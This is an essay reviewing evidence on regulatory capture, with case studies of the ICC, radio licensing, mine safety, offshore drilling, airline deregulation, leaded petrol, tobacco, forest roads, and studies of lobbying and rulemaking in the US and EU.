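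The act generally forbade railroads to charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same route, which helps explain how regulation could have benefited them. Suppose a railroad competed with other lines between two cities but was the only one serving a small town along the way. Without the rule, it might charge $10 for the long trip and $12 for the short one. Under the rule, if it cut its long-haul price to $8 to win business, it could charge no more than $8 for the short haul, so price wars became more expensive to start. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, also used share prices, and concluded that the act benefited both the railroads and the short-haul shippers. Long-haul shippers, who had benefited from the price wars, presumably lost. On this account, the law gave the railroads something they valued and also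 did what many of its supporters wanted, which is ordinary legislative bargaining and falls far short of proving capture.

The historian William Novak disputes capture theorists' tendency to assume that reformers set up commissions without much thought about how industry might influence them. Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, argues that Americans had worried about private interests corrupting government long before anyone spoke of capture, and that much Progressive regulation aimed to control exactly that. There is good evidence that the danger was familiar. In 1893 the economist Richard Ely, quoted in *From Regulation to Deregulation and Back*, warned that the interests that spend money to win favours from government will also spend it to ward off "vexatious regulation", which is what came to be called corrosive capture 120 years later. Novak (2023), in *American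 Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, adds that the ICC's first chairman brought in the economist Henry Carter Adams to produce its railway statistics, and that Adams came away from the work a critic of laissez-faire. But people can see a danger and still fail to prevent it, so Novak's evidence about what reformers intended doesn't settle how the commission behaved.

The Interstate Commerce Commission's behaviour seems to have changed more than once. Supreme Court decisions left it with little control over rates until 1906, when, as Harbeson notes, the Hepburn Act gave it effective control. The historian Albro Martin argued in 1971 that the commission then deprived the railroads of so much capital that it set off their long decline. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, thinks Martin gave too little weight to competition from trucks, cars and airlines. Even so, Martin's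 account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commission was giving the railroads what they wanted.

By the mid-1930s, trucks were taking business from the railroads by undercutting their rates. According to *Sunsetting the ICC*, the government responded by putting truckers under the ICC too, when it could have loosened its regulation of the railroads instead. This looks much more like what Olney had predicted. If it was capture, it came some forty years after the evidence people usually cite for it.

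### The 1927 radio decision

In 1927 the new Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies set aside for broadcasting, though a wider band would have had room for more stations. The economist Thomas Hazlett later made the refusal into a classic story of capture. He argued that the commission refused because existing broadcasters wanted to keep out competitors.

The story fits Hazlett's wider view of early radio. In his account, as the Hoover Institution describes it, the Commerce Department had already worked out in the early 1920s how to recognise stations' property rights. Most histories say instead that Washington had to step in because stations were drowning out each other's signals. If that problem already had a solution, whom was the new commission meant to serve?

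Decker and Moss (2014), in *Capturing History*, went back to the records of the commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band. Wallach reports that Hazlett had relied heavily on one magazine, *Radio Broadcast*, and that the wider record contradicts him. Radio engineers worried that new channels would cause interference, manufacturers worried that a wider band would make existing sets obsolete, and amateurs did not want commercial stations to take more of the usable spectrum. The broadcasters, who had supposedly engineered the refusal, were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of a wider band. *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), the volume's introduction to these chapters, adds that listeners backed the commission too.

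Much of the industry opposed this decision, so the industry can hardly have captured it, and Moss and Carpenter put the evidence of capture in this episode at "essentially zero". Decker and Moss suggest that such mistakes happen when a historian infers the intent behind a policy from who gained by it, as Stigler advised, and someone else then cites the resulting history as evidence for Stigler's theory. Writers can also attribute the capture claim to the wrong person. According to Carpenter and Moss, the economist Ronald Coase criticised the design of broadcast regulation in 1959 without claiming that anyone had captured it, yet an article in ProMarket credits Coase with the capture claim and then corrects him for it.

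Still, the commission made other decisions that suited the big broadcasters better. It created twenty-four clear channels, frequencies on which a single powerful station could broadcast over a wide area without interference, and gave twenty-one of them to stations affiliated with the networks. That doesn't prove capture either, since it shows only who gained, but the commission could have favoured the networks even if capture doesn't explain its decision on the width of the band.

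The broad support for the 1927 decision is also slightly less reassuring because the set makers were themselves an industry, with a commercial reason to protect the receivers they were selling. Their interest happened to coincide with that of families who had just bought one. The people who would have founded or listened to the stations that were never created had few advocates besides the broadcasters who favoured expansion.

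### Coal mines

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, in the worst American mining disaster for forty years. *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014), which discusses the law after the explosion, describes it as well suited to common and foreseeable dangers but less effective than it should be. Critics of the regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, have a simpler explanation. They say that mine owners dominate the agency, so it neglects prevention until miners die, and that it then becomes strict for a while before the owners regain control.

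Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, offer another explanation of the same cycle. Inspectors work under political appointees, who answer to elected politicians, so when the politicians' goals change, the inspectors' behaviour should too. The agency goes easy on mine owners ("forbearance"), but how easy depends on who is in office and whether the public is paying attention.

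The capture explanation can be tested with data. Mine owners want much the same things under every president, so if they controlled the agency, enforcement should change little between administrations. In Moss and Carpenter's summary, Gordon and Hafer found that political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond industry's influence, and that public attention to mine safety also affected it.

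Measuring this is hard because mine owners can anticipate a strict administration and make their mines safer to avoid trouble. Inspectors could then issue 1,000 citations a year under both a lenient president and a strict one, even though they had become stricter under the second. Moss and Carpenter say that the result holds when Gordon and Hafer allow for this strategic behaviour.

Wallach admits that many observers may find the distinction between capture and forbearance too fine to care about, since the miners died either way. But the remedies differ. More honest inspectors would help if mine owners have corrupted the current ones. If voters have instead elected a government that wants to go easy on mine owners, an honest inspector will carry out that policy, and the remedy is to win an election or pass a law that leaves appointees less discretion.

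An effect "over and above" that of industry still leaves room for a considerable industry effect. Industry may also exert influence through politicians. Among models of influence by threat, Carpenter and Moss cite a 2005 paper by Gordon and Hafer on corporate political spending as a signal to the bureaucracy. A company that spends heavily on politics shows an agency how much trouble it could cause. If so, some of what looks like obedience to politicians may be fear of the mine owners who back them.

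Leniency between disasters isn't clearly bad for the public. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* compares mines before and after a disaster elsewhere in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower and productivity 11 per cent lower. So mines can become much safer when the people in charge are frightened enough. But the lost output cost about two and a half times as much as the extra safety was worth, using published estimates of the value of avoiding deaths and injuries. By that standard, the caution that follows a disaster goes too far and a more relaxed regime could be in the public interest, though miners might reasonably prefer a different standard. The estimate is also rough, as the wide range for accidents suggests, and it doesn't separate the efforts of inspectors from those of frightened managers.

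Conditional forbearance would be nearly as worrying as capture in a world enforcer. A mining regulator that becomes vigilant after each disaster can still try to prevent the next one, but an authority meant to prevent a catastrophe that can happen only once would become vigilant too late.

### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster?* that, at first glance, the Minerals Management Service is perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. The agency, a branch of the Interior Department with about 1,600 employees, regulated offshore drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and the resulting spill released roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil. By then there was public confirmation of bribery, excessive gifts, drug use and sexual misconduct involving agency staff and people from the industry. A columnist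 in the *Wall Street Journal* called the agency a rubber stamp for BP, the company drilling the well. The agency's safety rules also included standards drafted by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group.

Commentators mostly took capture for granted and argued about its cause. Some blamed the agency's conflicting missions, and others its habit of collaborating with the companies it regulated. Carrigan thinks they should first have asked how far the industry had captured the agency, and how much this contributed to the spill. He assigns much of the responsibility to elected politicians and the public. Legislators had given the agency potentially incompatible aims, and the public broadly favoured producing more energy. In Wallach's paraphrase, the agency was embracing its mandate when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had previously been off limits.

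This is a persuasive account of why the agency cared so much about production. Carpenter judges the public interest by the intent of statutes, and an agency that leases the seabed quickly because elected officials want it to is not betraying that intent. But wanting oil quickly is different from wanting careless drilling. Although many voters have opinions about the price of petrol, almost none have opinions about how a crew should test the cement in a well. Stigler's argument about ignorant voters applies fully to such technical questions, so a public consensus about drilling is very weak evidence of whether the public would have accepted the safety rules.

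The trade group's standards don't clearly support either side. Its engineers knew more about deepwater wells than the government's did, and an honest regulator short of expertise might well have borrowed from them, as in McCarty's model. But the group also lobbied for the companies that would have to pay for stricter rules. To tell whether the borrowing amounted to capture, we would need to know what the agency would have required if it had written its own rules, and whether the industry had pressed it not to write them.

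The gifts and bribes are better evidence of intent, since companies that take inspectors on outings usually want something in return. But the evidence doesn't link any particular favour to a decision that made the blowout more likely. That gap doesn't rule out industry influence. Moss and Carpenter themselves say that special interests "did buffet" the agency, and that voters and legislators pushed it in the same direction. Most plausibly, both kinds of pressure affected the agency, and the industry had most influence over technical details that nobody else was watching.

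After the spill, the Interior Department abolished the agency and replaced it. Moss and Carpenter use this as an example of how to deal with strong corrosive capture. But if Carrigan is right, the same politicians would demand fast drilling from the new agency too, and replacing the staff would do little to change that.

### Selection and political demand

All four cases attracted attention because they were famous, and fame is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. A capture story spreads if it includes a cynical letter or a drug scandal, so re-examining famous stories should turn up many weak ones even if capture is common. To estimate how common it is, researchers would have to sample agencies or decisions at random, including dull ones that nobody has accused of anything. The results are hard to predict, because many dull agencies may be honest, but agencies that nobody watches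 may also be the easiest to capture.

The contributors who set out to correct misdiagnoses also left out the most damaging case, the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of the airlines.

An agency that faithfully obeys its legislature can still serve the industry it regulates, if that industry has captured the legislature. This weakens the defence of the mining and drilling agencies, which is that they were following political superiors who had the voters' support. Oil and coal companies can influence both politicians and voters, because they contribute to campaigns, employ voters and pay for advertising. Kolko made a similar point about the railroads, which he said could always find some shippers to speak for them.

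Much of the political demand for offshore drilling would probably have existed without the industry's efforts, because voters everywhere buy petrol and want it to be cheaper. Voters have less reason to want lenient mine inspection, because hardly anyone outside the coalfields would notice its effect on an electricity bill. When a government is lenient with mine owners, then, the owners are more likely to have had something to do with it. Gordon and Hafer's evidence that enforcement changes with the administration can't rule out the owners' influence, because they may have helped to choose the administration.

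## Agencies that acted against the industries they regulated

American agencies have imposed, or seem to have imposed, heavy costs on airlines, makers of leaded petrol, cigarette companies and loggers, even though these powerful industries tried to stop them. No agency would do this if capture were universal. Some of these victories look less impressive on closer examination, and one may soon be undone.

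### Airlines and trucking

For nearly forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and most airlines wanted this regulation to continue. In February 1975 Donald Baker, of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion to favour the firms they were supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss cite this testimony in explaining why the board comes closest to proven capture. Political scientists called such arrangements "iron triangles", because the agency, the industry and the relevant members of Congress all had a stake in keeping competition out. Few people expected these arrangements to end, but they did in airlines, trucking and telephones, and Derthick and Quirk tried to explain why in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985).

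The Civil Aeronautics Board's own leaders began the move toward airline deregulation. Under John Robson, whom President Ford appointed in 1975, the board told Congress that it favoured more competition. Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter appointed in 1977, went further, approving deep discounts and licensing several airlines at once to fly the same route. In November 1977 Congress opened air cargo to almost any American applicant, which Moore, in *Deregulating Transportation*, called a major reform for a minor industry. The Airline Deregulation Act followed in October 1978. It ended the board's power over domestic routes in 1981 and over fares a year later, and no later Congress has restored those controls. The board closed at the end of 1984.

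Derthick and Quirk give ideas much of the credit for reform. In Wallach's summary, the theory of capture, which held that reform was nearly hopeless, changed how politicians talked about regulation, and this let officials serve the general public at the expense of organised interests. The heads of the criticised commissions came to agree with their critics, Congress followed them, and the industries gave way with surprisingly little resistance.

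Demand from business explains little of this. Alan Altshuler, a policy scholar, notes that no substantial business constituency wanted reform, because the firms with the most at stake had already found ways around the rules. The largest shippers could use private or contract trucks, which were virtually exempt from regulation, and agricultural shippers had won an exemption too. The airlines also had allies in Congress. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Jimmy Carter (1977-1981)*, a former White House aide recalls that Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for airlines and had their heavy support, wanted only a narrow bill.

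Similarly, the ICC began granting trucking licences more freely in the late 1970s, before Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980.

Economists have a rival explanation, reflected in the title of McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation: economists or economics?* The board fixed fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often, with emptier planes and better meals. This used up much of the profit that high fares were meant to protect. On this view, the airlines had little left to defend by the 1970s, which would explain their passivity well. It fits trucking badly, because an operating licence there still sold for a large sum. Both explanations may be partly right.

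The board had protected the airlines for decades. Presidents who wanted reform appointed new leaders, and those leaders reversed its policy. The case is therefore much better evidence that capture can be cured than that agencies resist it. Robson's motives also fit badly with the idea that officials can be bought. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that one doesn't often get the chance to change things very significantly. But the cure was to remove the board's power, which would not help with an agency whose power the public needs.

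### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. The Ethyl Corporation and other makers of the additive wanted to keep selling it, and many refiners wanted to keep using it because the alternatives cost more.

Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits, so in January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974. A separate rule to protect people's health was much more controversial, and the EPA hesitated over it until an environmental group won a court order requiring a decision within thirty days. In November 1973 the agency announced limits that would fall from 1.7 grams of lead per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979, averaged over all the petrol a refinery made.

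The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had not proved that lead from cars was harming anyone. In January 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Ethyl by two votes to one. In March 1976 the full court reversed the panel by five votes to four, holding in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

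The timetable slipped, partly because petrol was scarce in 1979, and in 1982 the Reagan administration set out to relax the limits. By then a national survey had found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the use of lead in petrol. After a public outcry, the EPA tightened the rules instead. It also applied the new limits to leaded petrol alone, because the old ones averaged lead across all petrol, which let a refiner whose output was half unleaded put 1.0 gram in every leaded gallon and still meet a limit of 0.5.

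| From | Limit for large refiners, in grams of lead per gallon |
|---|---|
| October 1980 | 0.5, averaged over all petrol |
| November 1982 | 1.1, leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5, leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1, leaded petrol only |
| January 1996 | Congress's ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles |

The EPA's phase-out of leaded gasoline is the strongest of these cases. The makers of the lead additive lost nearly their whole American market, and the EPA estimated in 1985 that the benefits of the final cuts would be several times their cost. The phase-out has lasted, though small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

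But the EPA had a lot of help. An environmental group forced it to decide, carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their own reasons, and large refiners did not want smaller competitors to get looser limits. Other agencies supplied much of the medical evidence. *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking* (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, 2014) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gradually lowered the lead exposure it considered acceptable and organised screening for children, although some insurers and local governments objected.

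### Tobacco

Cigarette companies wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to leave them unregulated, as it always had. The agency could argue that it had jurisdiction because nicotine is a drug and cigarettes deliver it. But claiming jurisdiction created a problem, because the law allowed the FDA to approve only drugs and devices that were safe and effective, and nobody could make a cigarette safe.

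Cuéllar traces the change to a 1986 report by the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, on second-hand smoke, which undermined the idea that smokers harmed only themselves. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner a few years later, was supposed to clean up after a scandal over generic drugs, but career staff persuaded him to take on tobacco as well. He expected a fight, so he delayed the rule while the staff built a long record of evidence on how nicotine works. He also secured the support of President Clinton and Vice President Gore. The 1996 rule focused on children. It restricted sales to minors and advertising near schools, and it barred tobacco companies from sponsoring sporting events.

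In 2000 the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the rule because Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. The companies' market value rose markedly at the news, which suggests investors had expected the rule to be costly.

The FDA kept its expertise and gave lawmakers informal technical help even while the George W. Bush administration declined to support a tobacco bill. In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA broad power over tobacco and went further than the 1996 rule, for example by banning most flavoured cigarettes. Supporters of the industry failed to get the weaker, separate agency they had proposed, but they did better on menthol, which the Act exempted from the flavour ban. The FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

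Wallach has two objections to telling this as a story of an agency overcoming capture. One is that people had honest reasons to oppose the 1996 rule. Every former chief counsel of the FDA thought the agency was exceeding its authority, and the drug law seemed to require taking cigarettes off the market, which might have created a chaotic black market. This objection is fair, and a majority of the Supreme Court agreed that the FDA lacked the authority. An FDA that had left tobacco alone would therefore not necessarily have been captured, although the industry did oppose the rule.

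Wallach also objects that Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, lobbied aggressively for FDA regulation in the 2000s. The company may have wanted regulation to protect its position, since a dominant brand benefits when nobody can advertise much, and a new company would struggle with requirements that Philip Morris could easily afford. Wallach complains that Cuéllar's chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume dismisses this possibility, even though it is the kind of capture Stigler described.

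Cuéllar answers that Philip Morris first fought the FDA alongside its rivals, and changed its position only after the failed rule and nationwide lawsuits had turned the public against the industry. Most other tobacco companies kept opposing the bill. *What Makes Reform Happen*, a 1983 Cato Institute article, describes a similar reversal in environmental regulation, where established firms fought the controls of the 1960s and later defended them against reform. Both positions could be rational, according to the article. Suppose a firm must spend $10 billion to comply with a rule that later gains it $4 billion by protecting it from competition. The firm should oppose the rule at first, but want to keep it once the $10 billion is spent.

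Philip Morris would almost certainly have preferred no FDA regulation in 1995, so the agency acted against the company. By 2009 some regulation looked inevitable, and Philip Morris may well have helped shape a version that suited it. An agency can impose regulation that an industry opposes and still leave the largest firm with an advantage over the others.

### Drug approval

The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell. By Wallach's account, Carpenter finds that Stigler's kind of capture, through barriers to entry, does not fit the agency, though Carpenter's *Corrosive Capture?* (2014) observes that a gatekeeper to such a vast industry looks like an obvious candidate for capture. In a Pharmaceutical Executive interview (*Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*), Carpenter points out that drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly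 opposed many of the FDA's growing powers.

Carpenter is more worried about corrosive capture, the weakening of rules or enforcement. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA has accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with industry. He is sympathetic to the view that this dependence has let the companies shape the debate about how to regulate drugs, and has led to hurried, lax reviews. His 2004 model suggests that a deadline could do harm by forcing a decision while the regulator still has something useful to learn.

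But patients also want quick decisions, and some die waiting for a good drug, so the fees are a reason to look for corrosion but don't prove it.

They haven't protected the agency from politicians either. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) notes that the FDA stops collecting fees during government shutdowns, and concludes that it suffers from both industry influence and political dysfunction. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, by a former employee of the agency's drug centre, describes large numbers of colleagues being laid off or resigning. If the FDA's independence rests on its expertise, these departures could take away much of that independence without any action by drug companies.

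### The roadless rule

The Forest Service manages the national forests and sells timber from them. Timber companies wanted roads into areas that had none. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton presidency, the service prohibited most road building and logging across about 58 million acres of these roadless areas. According to comments by the Harvard Emmett Environmental Law and Policy Clinic (2026), which opposes repealing the rule, the service had warned that decisions made one forest at a time could gradually erode roadless areas nationwide. Each new road might look harmless to a local manager. The service also had a multibillion-dollar backlog of repairs on its existing roads.

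The law professor Steven Croley made the rule a case study in *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008), along with the FDA's tobacco rule and the EPA's 1997 limits on ozone and fine particles. His explanation centres on procedure. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, contrast it with a 1987 theory by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast that legislators impose procedures on agencies to control them. Croley thinks procedures also free agencies from legislators. Without public notice, a timber company with a Washington office would still hear what the Forest Service was planning, but most hikers wouldn't. Notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency must publish a draft and answer comments, therefore helps poorly connected people most. It also lets an agency show Congress how much support it has.

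The roadless rule fits this explanation well. The Forest Service held about 600 public meetings and received about 1.6 million comments, most of them favourable. But it also had a sympathetic president, and the roadless areas supplied only a tiny share of the country's timber, so the cost to the industry as a whole was modest.

The George W. Bush administration replaced the rule in 2005, and courts disagreed about it for years before an appeals court upheld the original rule in 2011. Idaho and Colorado now have their own rules. On 18 August 2026 the Trump administration proposed to repeal the national rule. Montoya Bryan (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves ahead to end roadless rule on national forests* that the Forest Service now calls it a one-size-fits-all restriction that gets in the way of reducing wildfire risk. The repeal was still a proposal on 6 October, when Friends of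 the Clearwater and Wilderness Watch (2026) filed comments opposing it. According to those comments, it would cover about 44.7 million acres.

Those comments quote the government's stated reasons, which include deregulation and more timber production. An elected administration is pursuing these aims openly, so the repeal isn't good evidence that loggers have captured the service. It does show a limit to Croley's explanation, because the service is using notice and comment again, this time to remove the protection. The procedure can help an agency act, but it doesn't determine which side the agency takes.

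### Why some agencies have more independence

Cuéllar offers a more general explanation. He says an agency has "partial autonomy" when its officials lead a major policy change that neither pressure from interest groups nor control by politicians explains. In his model, politicians first decide whether to give the agency authority. Its head can then do nothing, act alone, or use time and political capital to build a coalition of career staff and outside groups. Industry then decides whether to retaliate.

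A coalition can make it worthwhile for an agency head to act despite the threat of retaliation. As an invented example, suppose a new policy is worth 10 to the head, but retaliation would subtract 12 if the agency acted alone. The head would do nothing, since 10 − 12 = −2. If building a coalition subtracts 3 but reduces the damage from retaliation to 4, acting is worth 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so the head goes ahead. Public trust in the agency's expertise also makes action more likely, because it makes interference riskier for politicians.

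Besides the FDA, Cuéllar examines the Department of Agriculture's meat inspectors, who for most of the twentieth century judged carcasses largely by eye, a method that could not detect dangerous bacteria. After contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed several people and poisoned about 500, the department decided to make companies identify and control the points where contamination could occur. Many meat processors liked this until the department added tests for E. coli and salmonella, which they fought in Congress and the courts. The department issued the rule anyway in 1996, with support from consumer groups and the White House. Over roughly the next two years, salmonella contamination fell by as much as half in young chickens. An appeals court later limited the department's power to close plants that failed the salmonella standard.

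The third agency, the CDC, suspected around 1980 that aspirin could give children with viral infections Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain. Aspirin makers pleaded for more time and the White House reportedly interfered, but the CDC published its findings. Warning labels appeared only after a second study.

Cuéllar contrasts these agencies with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which regulates gun dealers and has been far less independent of them. The health agencies had scientific expertise, a reputation for using it impartially, and allies outside government. Their statutes were also broad, while the firearms bureau's are narrow, and Congress has attached spending restrictions that stop the bureau from gathering some information. In *ATF* (2022), the gun-control group Giffords calls the bureau captured and asks Congress to repeal the restrictions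 that keep it from requiring dealers to take inventory and from releasing data about guns traced from crimes. If Congress imposed these limits, the gun lobby succeeded mainly with Congress, and the bureau may just be obeying the law.

The comparison can't show which of these advantages mattered most, because the health agencies had nearly all of them and the firearms bureau had few. An agency's reputation could also come partly from winning. The CDC is a better test. Cuéllar notes that it has faced constraints on studying gun violence, although it had the same scientists and much the same reputation as when it studied aspirin. This suggests that the strength of the opposition, and whether the public sees an issue as scientific or cultural, can matter more than an agency's expertise. Divisions within industry also helped the EPA with lead, and Cuéllar thinks they helped in tobacco and meat.

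### What the successes can establish

Scholars chose these cases because the agencies defeated industry or at least resisted it. That selection is not a problem if the question is whether agencies can ever resist, because the lead rules alone refute the claim that industry always wins. Moss and Carpenter consider the differences between agencies fundamental to the study of prevention because those differences give researchers something to explain.

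We can't use these cases, or the famous capture stories, to estimate how often agencies resist the industries they regulate. All three of the rules Croley studied come from the Clinton years, and Moss and Carpenter note that the media followed Cuéllar's cases intensively.

A list of contested rules also leaves out agencies that never tried. In Cuéllar's model, an agency head who expects severe retaliation proposes nothing, so there is no rule to list. The FDA had its drug law from 1938 but did not try to regulate cigarettes under it until the 1990s. A list made in 1980 would have left out tobacco, although the evidence that smoking kills was already overwhelming.

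## Statistical studies of lobbying and rulemaking

Researchers have estimated how much influence industry usually has by comparing what each group wanted with what it got across many decisions, including routine ones. In American rulemaking, business usually does better than other groups, but results for legislation are much less consistent.

Rulemaking suits this method because agencies publish the draft rule, the comments, and a preamble to the final rule that explains their choices. Suppose an agency proposes that trucking firms inspect their brakes every 30 days. The firms ask for 90 days, a safety group asks for 14, and the agency chooses 60 for the final rule. A researcher would code what each commenter requested, compare the two versions of the rule, and record a move toward business. One such move is weak evidence of business influence, because 60 days may be the better rule, but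 the same pattern in dozens of unrelated rules would be stronger evidence.

Coding by hand is slow, so early samples were small. Newer studies use software to search for wording that appears in both a comment and the final rule, or use language models to read the comments.

### Comments on American rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias toward Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, on subjects such as transport and labour. They found that business commenters, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules. Business had more influence where it filed a larger share of the comments.

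Comparing business with everyone else hides conflicts within business. One provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, told regulators to limit debit card fees. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets were exempt, but they feared that the limit would become the market norm and asked the Federal Reserve for a separate, higher rate. The Fed didn't adopt their suggestion. While drafting the rule, Fed officials held individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and other large banks, but none with a small bank.

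Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, tell this story and test whether it is typical. They collected all 264,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules from seven agencies and matched 5,869 of the commenting organisations to data on their wealth. About 12 per cent of commercial banks had commented, compared with 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of other non-profits. Size explains only part of this difference. Among institutions with about $1 billion in assets, the predicted chance of commenting was 29 per cent for a commercial bank and 12 per cent for a non-profit savings association.

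Carpenter and colleagues measured success by counting the words in every run of ten or more that appeared in both the comment and the final document but not in the draft. Wealthier companies scored higher, but organisations with more members did not. Most of the advantage seemed to come from the comments themselves, because larger companies used more technical terms and cited more law, while campaign donations and lobbying spending explained little. The researchers warn that this last analysis needs strong assumptions, and that an agency and a commenter may both have copied a passage from elsewhere.

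Not all the top scorers were rich. Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to apply trading restrictions to banks' top employees as well as to the banks, and the SEC did. Standard & Poor's, the credit rating agency, asked the SEC to drop a requirement to track whether certain debts were paid off, and the SEC dropped it.

Concessions like these can be worth a lot of money. Libgober (2020) compared the requests in comments on financial rules with the text of the rules and found that concessions were widespread and correlated with market outcomes.

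### Hidden sponsors

A regulator has good reason to discount what a firm says about a rule that would cost it money. A charity with no obvious stake is more credible, which gives the firm a reason to find one that agrees with it.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, linked grants from the foundations of large American companies to a set of 981,232 comments that organisations filed between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a grant, the charity was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. The researchers compared each firm and charity with the same pair in other years, so shared subject matter, such as oil companies funding groups that work on energy, doesn't fully explain the result. The charity's comment also resembled the donor's more closely after a grant. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule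 more closely resembled the donor's comment.

Some charities may sell their opinions. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but described the evidence as unclear after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million. Alternatively, firms may look for charities that already agree with them and pay for the time it takes to write a comment. Bertrand and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations. Even under the second, the firm has chosen which charities can afford to speak, which is a problem if the regulator doesn't know about the grants. A Monsanto executive, discussing advocates the company funded to defend its weedkiller Roundup, wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

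The practice is common enough to distort other research. On rules with the largest effects, agencies received about three comments from charities with financial ties to a commenting firm for every five comments from firms. A researcher who codes those charities as non-business will underestimate the advantage of business, because some of the charities' victories partly belong to their donors. Only foundation grants are traceable, and firms that want secrecy can give directly. In the earlier *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), the same economists estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would be two and a half times the annual contributions of companies' political action committees.

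### Legislation in Washington and Brussels

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reached a very different conclusion about American policymaking as a whole. The researchers followed 98 issues for four years each and conducted more than 300 interviews. Their paper *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007) describes the issues as randomly selected. Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Nearly every issue had two sides, and according to UNC Endeavors, the side with more lobbyists, donations and money won only half the time.

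This is strong evidence that the richer side doesn't simply buy the outcome, but weaker evidence that wealth doesn't matter. Most lobbying is about whether to change existing policy, which already reflects earlier lobbying. An industry that won a tax break in 1985 only has to prevent its repeal. If it later spends heavily on a second tax break and fails, the study records that the spending failed, though the industry still has the first one. Some groups' interests also never come up for debate. According to a Cato Institute review, the team believes that money secures a place in Washington politics, while the issues of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda.

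The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the study by Baumgartner's team with one by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten leading industries on over 2,000 policy questions. Those positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. The two results are compatible because Baumgartner's team asked whether rich lobbies beat poorer ones, while Gilens and Page asked whether lobbies beat the public. If two well-funded lobbies fight each other and the public has no lobby, money will seem not to matter in the first study and organised interests will seem to dominate in the second.

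In the European Union, business often loses. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They asked Commission officials to place 1,043 lobbying groups and firms on scales from 0 to 100, one for each of 112 disputed issues. The officials also placed the final outcome and the default, meaning what would happen if no law passed. A group's success was

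distance from its ideal to the default − distance from its ideal to the outcome.

On one issue, tyre and car manufacturers did not want the noise limits for tyres tightened. That was also the default, so their position and the default were both at 0. Environmental groups were at 100, and the outcome was about 75. The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

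Across all the issues, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost. Among business lobbyists, 39 per cent gained and 44 per cent lost. Dür and colleagues attribute this difference to the Commission's interest in producing legislation. Most of what it can propose is regulation, which firms tend to oppose and citizen groups tend to want.

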